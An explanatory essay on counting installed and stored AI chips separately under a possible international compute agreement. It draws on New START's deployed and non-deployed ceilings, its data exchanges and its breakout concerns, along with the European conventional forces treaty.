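# Counting installed and stored AI chips separately, after New START's deployed and non-deployed arms

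## What does it mean to count AI chips by whether they are installed?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the large parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. Counting AI chips by whether they are installed means giving one figure for the chips that a company or state has running in data centres and another for those it has in storage, under repair or set aside as spares, instead of a single total. New START, a nuclear arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, is a precedent. It set one limit on deployed long-range nuclear arms and a higher limit on deployed and non-deployed arms combined. Researchers have proposed several international agreements to restrict AI chips, but no published proposal appears to work out the comparison with New START in full.

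### From chip to cluster

The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, about half of them Nvidia's, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by the research organisation Epoch AI. Nvidia's H100, a Hopper model, cost $34,000 when it was released in 2022. An AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven.

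An AI chip has to be installed in a server to work. Server makers mount several chips on boards with ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and network cards. Servers slide into a rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, and network cables join the racks into a cluster, which may hold tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. One common type of server holds eight GPUs. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a training cluster of such servers, each with eight Nvidia B300s. In a rack-scale system, the whole rack works as one machine. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes one example, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which has 18 trays with four GPUs and two CPUs each, and nine trays of switches that connect all 72 GPUs to one another.

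Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results over two networks. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) uses "scale-up domain" for the chips that share the fast network inside one server or rack, and "scale-out" for the slower network that joins these groups. The fast network carries about ten times as much data. In NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture*, a reference design for GB300 racks, the ratio is nine to one: each GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others in its rack, but only 100 gigabytes (800 gigabits) a second to GPUs in other racks. In an eight-GPU server, the fast network connects only the GPUs inside that server, so a group of nine GPUs also has to use the slower network.

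These layers matter for a count because a chip can be installed at one level but not at the next. A Blackwell chip may be in its tray and wired to 71 others while the rack is still in a crate. A rack may also be powered on in a data hall but not cabled to the racks beside it. Its 72 chips could then run a model, but they could not join a training run across the whole cluster.

### A common unit for unequal chips

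AI chips differ widely in power, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. The database Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by comparing how many 8-bit operations (simple calculations on low-precision numbers) each chip can perform per second at its peak:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of that chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal one H100. A hypothetical limit of 100,000 chips would therefore allow an owner of TPUv7s the equivalent of 230,000 H100s, but an owner of Trainium2s only about 67,000. A limit written in H100-equivalents would allow both owners the same computing power. The world's cumulative stock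 had passed 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

The unit's weakness is that it relies on specifications on paper. Memory and the speed of the links between chips also affect how much work a chip does, especially in inference, the running of a finished model. A newer Epoch AI index accounts for both. *AI chips* reports that, by this index, capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An owner could therefore gain practical capacity by replacing old chips with new ones, even if its stock stayed level in H100-equivalents.

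### One chip's path

Nearly every leading AI chip begins on a silicon wafer at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that fabricates designs for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. TSMC then packages the processor with high-bandwidth memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The finished chip changes hands several times before it is used. The table gives each stage a category. These categories illustrate the comparison with New START and do not come from a treaty text.

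| Where the chip is | What happens there | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Fabrication, packaging, testing | None yet |
| Server maker | Workers fit the finished chip into a tray and perhaps a rack | Stored |
| Warehouse or loading dock | The chip waits for a place in a data centre | Stored |
| Data-centre rack with power, cooling and network | The chip runs, or can run at once | Installed |
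| Repair bench, or on its way back to the maker | Technicians test, repair or replace it | In repair |
| Parts shelf | A working chip waits to replace one that fails | Spare pool |
| Warehouse again | The owner has removed a working chip to move or resell it | Stored |
| Scrapyard | A recycler destroys it | Out of the count |

Few chips move through this list once and in order. Suppose a chip fails in a running rack and a technician replaces it with a spare. The failed chip's status changes from installed to in repair, and the replacement's changes from spare to installed. The owner's total and the number installed stay the same, but the spare pool shrinks by one.

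Some chips fit two categories. A cold spare on a shelf is plainly out of service, but a hot spare already has power and a place in the cluster. It would pass most physical tests of being installed, even though it sits idle until it is needed.

Retired chips are hard to count because they may still work. Epoch AI found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, for designs from Nvidia's V100 onward. Chips stay in wide use after that. An owner that replaces its chips early is left with working hardware to store, sell or destroy. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its sales figures because it considers their effect small while the stock grows so fast. A treaty would need to account for them, because an owner could otherwise remove working chips from the count by calling them scrap.

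### Why limit chips at all?

The proposals that go furthest are motivated by fear of what AI may become. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to progress toward superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that developers do not know how to control such a system and that it could cause human extinction. Experts disagree about how likely extinction is. Scher and colleagues add that a halt would help against lesser dangers, such as mass unemployment and the misuse of AI by criminals or governments, so people who doubt the extinction argument might still support one.

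Chips are the part of AI development that outsiders can most easily find and count. AI progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. Algorithms can spread as files or ideas, but chips are expensive, specialised objects, and a frontier model needs thousands of them. They also come from very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points to TSMC's near-monopoly on advanced chip-making, the three memory makers, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. It argues that monitors could therefore follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, and that governments could halt production altogether if tracking failed.

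Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s fill two eight-GPU servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. Among the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two include caps on chip production and two set a maximum processing speed. A similar measure would cap the number of chips each state or company may hold. Its advantage is that it would limit the largest training run a holder could attempt with its declared chips, even if the holder later broke the rules on how the chips may be used.

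Any limit on AI chips faces serious objections, however an agreement sorts the chips. Better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given capability requires, so a ceiling that is safe one year may be too high a few years later. As the ceiling is lowered, smaller hidden sites begin to matter, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail. Smugglers also get chips past existing controls, and Epoch AI estimates that they had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export rules. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up some benefits of AI and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it.

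### What a single total hides

A chip that is already running can start training a model today, while a chip in a crate can't perform any operations. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, should perform about 2 × 10^21 operations a second. At that peak rate, which real training runs do not reach, the campus would need a little over eight minutes to perform the 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues set as their threshold.

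A stored chip needs a building with enough cooling and power before it can run. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, and fans cannot remove that much heat, so the building needs liquid cooling. It also needs electricity from the grid or its own power plant. Epoch AI estimates that a whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so 100,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts each would need about 200 megawatts. Construction at Abilene takes around two years, though Epoch AI notes that xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days.

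The wait is much shorter if the owner has empty powered slots, which are rack positions that already have electricity, cooling and a network connection. How much a stored chip matters therefore depends on its owner's buildings as well as on the chip.

Consider two hypothetical states that each hold one million H100-equivalents. The first has 900,000 installed and 100,000 stored, and the second has 400,000 installed and 600,000 stored. Both comply with a single ceiling of one million, and the total alone does not distinguish them. Today the first can bring more than twice as much computing power to a training run. The second can more than double its running capacity without buying a chip, once it has the data center space and electricity. A rival would want to know both facts, and how many empty slots the second state is building.

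Public statistics do not separate installed chips from stored ones. Epoch AI tries to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, whether or not they are online. In early January 2026, You and colleagues could not confirm that Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had a million Trainium2 chips in operation, but they thought Amazon had very likely acquired that many for the site, since installation takes time. The difference is small for an estimate of world supply, but under a treaty that limited running chips, it could determine whether the United States was in breach.

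### The model of New START

New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia to reduce their strategic nuclear arsenals verifiably. They signed it in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. They extended it once, in 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two arsenals without legally binding limits for the first time in decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026). It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the higher limit was meant to prevent breakout, in which a country exceeds the limits by suddenly returning reserves to service.

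The second invented state poses that problem, which makes the treaty a natural model for chips, though the match is far from exact. New START covered hundreds of launchers on each side, most of them silos or submarine tubes too large to move unnoticed, whereas there are tens of millions of AI chips and a truck can carry many of them.

To apply the treaty's method to chips, negotiators would have to settle three questions. The first is when a chip counts as installed, which might be when workers bolt its rack to the floor, when the power comes on, or when it runs its first job. The second is who could tell installed chips from stored ones. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, chiefly by their cooling equipment, but stored chips need no such equipment. The third is whether installed and stored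 chips each need their own limit, or whether one limit covering both would work as well if owners reported them separately.

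## How did New START separate deployed from non-deployed arms?

New START counted a missile, launcher or bomber as deployed based mostly on what it held or where it was at the time of the count. An ordinary silo was deployed while it held a missile and became non-deployed once a crew removed the missile. A chip agreement would likewise have to define when a chip counts as installed.

### The three ceilings

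Article II of New START (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*) limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. The limits applied from February 2018, seven years after the treaty took effect.

New START covered land-based missiles with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres and ballistic missiles launched from submarines. A launcher holds and fires such a missile, and may be a silo, a truck or a tube in a submarine. Bombers counted only if they were equipped for nuclear weapons. Each country could choose its own mix within the ceilings.

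At first the two governments planned only two limits, both on deployed forces. In July 2009, Presidents Obama and Medvedev agreed to set the limit on missiles and bombers between 500 and 1,100 and the limit on their warheads between 1,500 and 1,675, according to *The New START Treaty* (2022), a report by the US Congressional Research Service. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, explains that the negotiators added the ceiling of 800 during the talks to make breakout harder.

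The ceilings of 700 and 800 applied to different sets of objects. When a silo held a missile, the missile counted toward the 700 and the silo counted toward the 800. A bomber in normal service counted toward both ceilings, and a missile in a warehouse counted toward neither.

The gap of 100 between the two ceilings was therefore room for empty launchers and out-of-service bombers, not an allowance of 100 spare missiles. A country that deployed fewer missiles and bombers could keep more non-deployed launchers and bombers. With 700 deployed it could keep 100, and with 600 deployed it could keep 200.

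New START did not limit the number of spare missiles, but each country had to declare them. It could keep them only at certain kinds of site, such as submarine bases, storage and repair facilities, test ranges and factories, and could take no more than 30 days to move one between sites. Every missile carried a unique identifier, usually its factory serial number, and the two governments shared a database of each missile's location. The Congressional Research Service notes that a country would have violated the treaty if it had a spare missile at an unlisted site or at a different site from the one in the database.

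According to the Arms Control Association, the negotiators could leave spare missiles uncapped because the treaty's limit on empty launchers left a country few places to put them. The two sides also agreed to ban systems for reloading launchers rapidly. The rules for warheads were looser still, since the treaty neither limited nor tracked a warhead once a crew took it off a deployed missile.

| Item | When deployed | When non-deployed |
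|---|---|---|
| Missile | Under the ceiling of 700 | No ceiling, but declared and monitored |
| Launcher | Under the ceiling of 800 | Under the ceiling of 800 |
| Nuclear bomber | Under both 700 and 800 | Under the ceiling of 800 |
| Warhead | Under the ceiling of 1,550 | No ceiling and no tracking |

If a chip corresponds to a missile and a powered slot to a launcher, a literal copy of New START would set one ceiling on installed chips and a higher one on powered slots, whether full or empty. It would not limit the number of stored chips, although owners would have to declare them and their locations. A combined ceiling on installed and stored chips is the more obvious way to copy the treaty, but it would be stricter towards stored chips than New START was towards stored missiles.

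### Launchers: what was inside

The first part of the treaty's Protocol, a long annex with the same legal force as the main text, defined the treaty's terms. A launcher for land-based missiles counted as deployed if it contained a missile and was not a test launcher, a training launcher or a launcher at a space launch site. A submarine tube counted as deployed if it contained a missile, was not intended for testing or training, and belonged to a submarine that had entered the water.

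The treaty counted a missile as deployed if it sat in a deployed launcher. If a crew loaded a missile into a silo at a test range, the silo was non-deployed because it was a test launcher, so the missile was non-deployed too, even if it was ready to fire. The silo counted towards the limit of 800, but the missile didn't count towards any limit. The definition also meant that the number of deployed missiles always equalled the number of deployed launchers, so readers can work out the non-deployed total from the published figures.

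These definitions did not depend on readiness. A missile with a fault still counted as deployed while it was in an ordinary silo. Under the same rule, a failed chip would count as installed until a technician removed it from its tray.

The 1991 START treaty counted every deployed launcher as holding a missile, and every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads. An empty silo therefore counted as loaded until its owner destroyed it by the agreed method. By 2008 the United States had 100 such silos, 50 that had once held Peacekeeper missiles and 50 that had held Minuteman IIIs. New START counted them only as non-deployed launchers, and only until the Air Force put them out of use, which it planned to do by filling them with gravel.

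START's presumption overstated what a country could fire, but the count changed only when someone built or destroyed a launcher. New START's count was more accurate, but it changed whenever a crew loaded or unloaded a missile, and the country had to report each change within five days.

The two countries did not want foreign inspectors in their shipyards because they could not adequately protect sensitive equipment there. They agreed to list a submarine in overhaul at its home base and to monitor it mainly with satellites and other national technical means. Its tubes still counted towards the limit of 800, so a long overhaul did not let a country have more launchers elsewhere.

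The treaty also fixed when an item entered the count:

| Item | When it began to count or be subject to the treaty's rules |
|---|---|
| Missile | On first leaving the factory |
| Truck launcher | On first leaving the factory |
| Silo | When workers first fitted and closed its door |
| Submarine tube | When its submarine first entered the water |
| Nuclear bomber | When its airframe first left the assembly building |

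Crews store and move some missiles in stages, so the treaty had to define what counted as one missile. For these types, which included all the American ones, the first stage alone counted as a missile. For types that come in a sealed launch canister, inspectors treated the canister as containing a missile from the day it left the plant where workers loaded it. A chip agreement would need a similar rule, since a chip may travel loose, in a tray or in a complete rack.

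The treaty counted soft-site launchers, which are fixed land-based launchers other than silos, as neither deployed nor non-deployed. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the only launchers at US space launch sites were soft-site launchers, so those sites added nothing to the US total.

### Bombers: where they stood

The negotiators classified nuclear bombers by location. A bomber was deployed unless it was a test aircraft or was at a repair or production facility. It remained deployed while it was in the air or visiting another base. Classifying bombers by whether they were loaded would not have worked, because neither country kept nuclear weapons on its aircraft from day to day, so every bomber would have counted as non-deployed. START had been stricter, counting a bomber as deployed even during repairs.

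Storing bombers' weapons separately also led to an odd rule for counting warheads. For missiles, each side counted the warheads actually on them. (Strictly, it counted re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads on their way back through the atmosphere, including cones with conventional warheads.) Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20 weapons. Twenty bombers that could each carry 16 weapons would therefore add 20 to the warhead count, though they could deliver 320. The United States justified this discount by arguing that bombers are too slow to be useful in a surprise first strike. A "warhead" in this treaty was a unit of account, as an H100-equivalent is for chips, and the choice of unit favoured bombers over missiles.

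Each country could have at most ten test bombers and could base them only at flight test centres. They counted towards the 800 but not the 700. The limit of ten existed because inspectors had no right to examine test bombers. Without it, a country could have moved ordinary bombers into the test category to take them out of the deployed count. The treaty put no separate limit on test launchers, which counted towards the 800.

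For chips, this suggests a small fixed sub-limit for any category that inspectors may not visit, such as, perhaps, chips at secret military sites. The sub-limit would also cap what an owner could gain by misusing the category without exceeding that limit.

Bombers awaiting elimination needed another special rule. The United States keeps retired aircraft at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, which the treaty classed as a storage facility. Nuclear bombers there still counted as deployed because they were not at a repair or production facility. But the treaty allowed deployed bombers to be based only at air bases. The two sides resolved the conflict by treating a bomber's base and its location separately. A bomber at Davis-Monthan remained formally based at its old air base, and the database listed it as located in Arizona.

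A retired bomber counted as deployed until workers had converted or eliminated it under the treaty's procedures, so until then it took up a place under all three ceilings. Owners therefore gained nothing under the limits by just calling a bomber retired, and they had a reason to complete its conversion or elimination. Owners of AI chips would have the same temptation to call working chips retired to keep them out of the count.

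### One missile through the counts

A hypothetical country has 660 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,400 warheads on them, and 790 launchers and bombers in total. One of its silos holds a missile with a single warhead.

A maintenance crew lifts the missile out of its silo. The empty silo becomes a non-deployed launcher, and the missile becomes a non-deployed missile. The deployed count falls to 659 and the warhead count to 1,399. The total of launchers and bombers stays at 790, because the silo counts whether it is full or empty.

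The crew then has a choice. It can repair the missile and put it back, or it can take a spare from storage and load that instead. Either way the deployed count returns to 660. If the crew uses a spare, the first missile stays in the repair shop as a non-deployed missile, outside all three ceilings. The effects of this and other common events are as follows:

| Event | Deployed missiles and bombers (700) | Warheads (1,550) | Launchers and bombers (800) | Spare missiles (no ceiling) |
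|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew lifts a one-warhead missile from its silo | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Crew loads a spare one-warhead missile | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Nuclear bomber arrives at a repair facility | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| New missile leaves the factory | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Workers finish a new silo | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Workers destroy an empty silo | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A country could thus lower its deployed count in an afternoon by unloading missiles, and raise it again by reloading them. The count capped at 800 changed only when a country built a launcher or bomber or put one permanently out of use, which usually takes months of construction or demolition.

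Replacing a failed chip with a spare is like loading a spare missile, and it doesn't change the number of powered slots. A country with several hundred launchers might report each replacement individually, but an owner of a million chips could have thousands to report.

### The figures for September 2022

The two countries exchanged their totals every six months. The exchange of 1 September 2022 was the last before Russia suspended its participation. TASS's *Russia, US exchanged weapons counts under New START Treaty in September* (2022) gives the figures the Russian Foreign Ministry published. The last row of the table is the third row minus the first.

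| | Ceiling | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 659 | 540 |
| Warheads on them | 1,550 | 1,420 | 1,549 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed and non-deployed | 800 | 800 | 759 |
| Non-deployed launchers and bombers | None | 141 | 219 |

Both countries were within all three ceilings, but each was close to a different one. Russia was one warhead below its limit. It had room for 160 more deployed missiles and bombers, but could add only one, carrying a single warhead, unless it removed warheads from others. The United States had room for 130 more warheads and 41 more deployed missiles or bombers. It had no room for another launcher, so it could not have finished a new silo without first removing a launcher or bomber from the count.

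Russia had more than 200 non-deployed launchers and bombers, and the United States had more than 100. Not all of them were available for use, since the figures include test and training launchers as well as empty silos and tubes.

The American figures also show the effect of the maintenance and repair rules. In March 2022 the United States declared 686 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,515 warheads, and a total of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. By September its deployed count had fallen by 27 and its warheads by 95, but the total was still 800, so the total alone would not have revealed the change. Bombers entering repair cannot explain the whole change, because each would have removed only one warhead from the count. Crews must also have taken missiles out of their launchers or reduced the number of warheads on them.

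The first public release under the treaty contained six numbers, three for each country, which the nuclear weapons analyst Kristensen called "slim picking" in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*. START had produced far more detailed public figures. The two governments held a database with numbers for each base, but the treaty kept coordinates, unique identifiers and site diagrams secret unless both agreed to release them. An outsider could work out that the United States had 141 non-deployed launchers and bombers, but could not tell from the totals how many were silos, submarine tubes or aircraft. The release also left out the number of spare missiles.

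Three totals of this kind would tell the public little about chips. If a state published its installed chips and its powered slots, a reader could subtract the chips from the slots to find how many slots were empty. But the number of stored chips would be disclosed only to the other government, as the number of stored missiles was.

The two sides also disagreed about what belonged in the totals. According to TASS, the Russian ministry complained that the American figures left out 41 B-52H bombers and 56 submarine tubes that the United States had declared converted, and four silos used for training. Russia argued that it could not verify whether the bombers and tubes were unable to use nuclear weapons. It also objected that the United States had invented "training silos", a category not in the treaty.

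The dispute over the training silos was about whether they counted as launchers. Russia relied on their earlier classification under START, which had counted them. The United States based its position on the silos' purpose. The Protocol defined a launcher as a device "intended or used to contain, prepare for launch, and launch" a missile, and the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* maintains that the training silos were not meant to do any of this and so were not launchers.

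If all 101 disputed items had counted, the American total would have been 901 instead of 800, the treaty's ceiling. The 41 bombers, if none was under repair, would also have raised the deployed count from 659 to its ceiling of 700.

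## Why limit arms that are not deployed, and did the limits hold?

New START's ceiling of 800 was meant to stop either country from holding a large reserve of launchers that it could load quickly. The treaty's other two ceilings covered only deployed arms. With only those two, a country could have taken the missiles out of hundreds of silos, stored them nearby and kept the silos in working order without breaking the treaty.

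Suppose a country had 700 deployed missiles, 300 empty silos and 300 spare missiles. It could load the silos and have 1,000 deployed missiles, 43 per cent over the limit, without building anything. The third ceiling would have allowed it only 100 empty silos, so loading them would give it at most 800 deployed missiles, 14 per cent over. It could still own the 300 spare missiles, but 200 of them would have no launcher. The Congressional Research Service applies this reasoning to Russia, saying that the ceiling limited how many missiles Russia could quickly add to its force, however many it stored.

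The ceiling also affected decisions in peacetime. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* points out that each country had to fit any new launchers it built and stored, and any old ones it kept, within the same limit of 800.

Russian officials also feared that the United States could create a reserve by later putting long-range missiles into silos that held missile-defence interceptors. The United States had converted five silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to hold these interceptors. According to the Arms Control Association, the negotiators addressed the concern by banning conversion in either direction. They exempted the five existing silos, which were not counted.

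### What the ceiling changed

The Congressional Research Service gives the totals from the first data exchange, in early 2011, and from February 2018, when the limits began to apply. The last row is the third row minus the first.

| | Ceiling | US, 2011 | US, 2018 | Russia, 2011 | Russia, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 652 | 521 | 527 |
| Warheads on them | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,350 | 1,537 | 1,444 |
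| Launchers and bombers, deployed and non-deployed | 800 | 1,124 | 800 | 865 | 779 |
| Non-deployed launchers and bombers | None | 242 | 148 | 344 | 252 |

Russia started below both limits on deployed arms but 65 above the limit of 800 that also counted non-deployed launchers. Its total rose to 911 in September 2014, apparently because new launchers were entering service faster than old ones were leaving, and then fell below 800 before the deadline. Critics of the treaty argued in 2010 that Russia would retire its ageing weapons anyway, so the limit may explain only part of the decline.

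The United States had to make cuts under all three ceilings. The Air Force removed 50 Minuteman III missiles from their silos but kept the silos, which left it with 400 deployed land-based missiles and 454 launchers for them, including four test launchers. These 50 silos are separate from the 100 older ones that it planned to fill with gravel. Several members of Congress wanted to keep every operational silo, and Congress restricted spending on the environmental study required before any demolition.

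The Navy disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, removing 56 tubes from the count. Without this change, the American total in 2018 would have been 856. Workers removed each disabled tube's hatch and any gas generator, which helps to eject the missile, but left the tube in the hull. Under the 1991 START treaty they would have had to cut out the submarine's missile section. The easier procedure saved money but left Russia less certain that the change was permanent.

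Some of the American reduction had little to do with usable reserves. Four other Trident submarines had been rebuilt to carry conventional cruise missiles. Under START, their 96 old tubes still counted as deployed launchers, although they could no longer hold ballistic missiles, according to the State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010). New START let the United States remove such "phantom" launchers from its total. Between February and September 2011, that total fell by 81 while the number of deployed missiles and bombers stayed at 882. The fall was probably due to the removal of phantom launchers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

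Once the cuts were complete, the ceiling of 800 constrained the United States more than the ceiling of 700 did. The US total was exactly 800 in every data exchange from September 2017 to September 2021 that the Congressional Research Service reports, so the United States could not have added a launcher without giving one up. Its deployed missiles and bombers varied between 651 and 675, which left room to deploy more.

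### Missiles and warheads in storage

A limit on launchers does not prevent a country from putting more warheads on the missiles it already has. Many long-range missiles can carry several warheads, and New START let each country deploy them with fewer than they could hold and keep the extra warheads in storage. A country could return those warheads to its missiles, which is known as uploading, without any new launcher or missile, though it would breach the treaty if its deployed warheads exceeded 1,550.

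The United States could have added many more warheads to its missiles. In March 2021 its 399 deployed Minuteman missiles carried one warhead each, and its 206 deployed Trident missiles carried 912 between them, for a total of 1,311. The Federation of American Scientists' *US Officials Give Confusing Comparisons Of US And Russian Nuclear Forces* (2020) puts the maximum load of American missiles at 2,720 warheads, about twice as many.

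The two governments chose early on to leave stored warheads out of the treaty. In April 2009 Presidents Obama and Medvedev announced that the talks would cover "strategic offensive arms", which the Congressional Research Service takes to exclude non-deployed stockpiles. The Federation of American Scientists (March 2010) noted that the United States resisted restrictions on its ability to upload stored warheads during the talks. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report on the treaty (2010) treats the stored warheads as a benefit, a hedge in case a type of warhead failed unexpectedly or relations with Russia deteriorated.

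Critics thought the treaty left too much uncontrolled. Christopher Ford objected in New Paradigms Forum's *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* that a country could apparently own any number of spare missiles, with any number of warheads in them, because the warhead limit applied only to deployed missiles. The National Institute for Public Policy (2020) called the possibility of rapid breakout a key flaw in the treaty's verification and wanted a future agreement to restore parts of START.

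The treaty's supporters had good answers to concerns about spare missiles. Besides limiting launchers, the treaty required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Soviet Union produced dozens of missiles a year in the 1980s, but by the time of New START Russia was adding fewer than ten a year to its force. The Service also considers the old fear of wartime reloading implausible, because crews would have to bring spare missiles to launchers in the field during a nuclear war, which Russia had never practised.

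Some critics feared that Russia could avoid the treaty's ceilings by putting its stored missiles on trains. The treaty defined a mobile launcher as a launching mechanism on a "self-propelled device", and a railway wagon does not propel itself. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee concluded that a rail launcher would still count toward the ceilings, because the broader definition of a launcher covered any device that held and launched a long-range missile. But it recommended that the Senate put this reading in a formal understanding.

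The supporters' argument about stored warheads was mainly about deterrence. If Russia cheated, the United States could respond by loading stored warheads onto its own missiles, so Russia would gain little. Russia could also legally build up the same kind of reserve, which gave it less reason to hide one. But to Russia the American reserve was a means of breakout, and the committee acknowledged that American uploading worried Russia and might lead it to improve its own ability to expand.

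Verification was another obstacle. In 1992 Robert Gates, then director of central intelligence, told the Senate that American agencies would have difficulty counting Russia's warheads and its non-deployed mobile missiles. The committee wrote in 2010 that both concerns remained.

New START relied on spot checks to verify deployed warheads. Inspectors received a list of the warheads on each missile at a base and chose one missile to examine, up to ten times a year. If one missile in ten secretly carried an extra warhead, inspectors who examined ten missiles chosen at random from the whole force would have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one violation. They received no such list for stored warheads, so they had nothing to check a sample against. A declared inventory would have given them a starting point, but checking declared warheads can't reveal a secret store elsewhere.

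According to the Congressional Record, a senator in the 2010 debate quoted Christopher Bond, the vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, who was certain that the United States could not reliably verify the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. Anyone who agreed with Bond had even less reason to expect that the United States could verify a limit on stored warheads.

Stored warheads were hard to count, but that does not seem to have been the main reason New START left them out, since the United States also wanted to keep its own. The US government did not regard the problem as permanent, and stated in the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* that later talks with Russia should cover non-deployed stockpiles.

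### Two treaties that capped reserves directly

START had limited some of the spare missiles that New START left uncapped. Under START, the United States and the Soviet Union could each keep at most 250 non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers, of which no more than 125 could be for rail launchers. Each could also keep at most 110 non-deployed mobile launchers, of which no more than 18 could be rail launchers.

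The negotiators singled out mobile missiles because they were hard to find. The United States had first proposed banning them, since it could not reliably locate the launchers in wartime and feared that the Soviet Union would hide extra missiles to reload the launchers. The Soviet Union refused, and the two sides compromised on caps, which limited the size of a possible breakout but did not rule one out.

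The caps depended on a reliable count of new missiles. American inspectors permanently monitored the missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia. A fence surrounded the site, and every vehicle large enough to carry a missile stage had to leave through one gate, which had scales and other measuring equipment. One inspector recalled that months could pass without a missile to inspect. Both countries also recorded the missiles' serial numbers and reported their movements between sites.

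New START dropped the caps and the permanent monitoring. The Senate committee notes that Russia had opposed keeping inspectors at the Votkinsk plant, partly because the United States had no similar plant for Russians to monitor. By then, 15 years of inspections had given the United States much more confidence in its count.

START had no comparable cap on spare missiles for silos or submarines. Its rules treated every submarine tube as holding a missile, so a missile in a storage bunker sometimes counted as deployed while an identical one beside it counted as non-deployed. The label depended on how many tubes the country had, according to the State Department.

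The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe took a different approach. NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed it in November 1990 to limit their conventional weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. It capped each group's total number of tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery pieces, and set a lower limit on how many of each could be in active units. The rest had to stay at designated permanent storage sites.

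| Weapon | Total for each group | Maximum in active units | Stored if active units were full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 3,500 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 2,700 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 17,000 | 3,000 |

Under the European treaty, a tank moved from a regiment to a storage site no longer counted as active but still counted toward the total, whereas a New START missile moved from a silo to a warehouse no longer counted toward any limit. The European treaty is therefore the closer model for a limit on all chips with a lower sub-limit on installed ones.

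The European treaty did not prevent breakout either. A group with full active units could bring 3,500 tanks out of storage and exceed its active limit by 21 per cent. But the total limit capped that increase, and the other side knew where the stored tanks were supposed to be. Combat aircraft and attack helicopters had no separate active limits, only totals of 6,800 and 2,000 respectively. Russia suspended its implementation of the treaty in 2007.

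### How the record ended

New START's limits held, according to the figures the two governments declared. Both announced that they had met the limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018. Russia cut its warhead count late. In September 2016 it declared 1,796 warheads, almost 250 above the coming limit. Some analysts took this as a sign that Russia would leave the treaty. Others pointed out that the limit did not yet apply and that Russia was deploying new missiles before retiring old ones. Russia declared 1,561 warheads a year later and had 1,444 by the deadline.

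The State Department certified that Russia was in compliance as of the end of 2020. Russia continued to dispute the American conversions of submarine tubes and bombers. The treaty required a country to demonstrate a disputed conversion method but gave the other country no right to reject it. The two countries extended the treaty in 2021 without settling the dispute.

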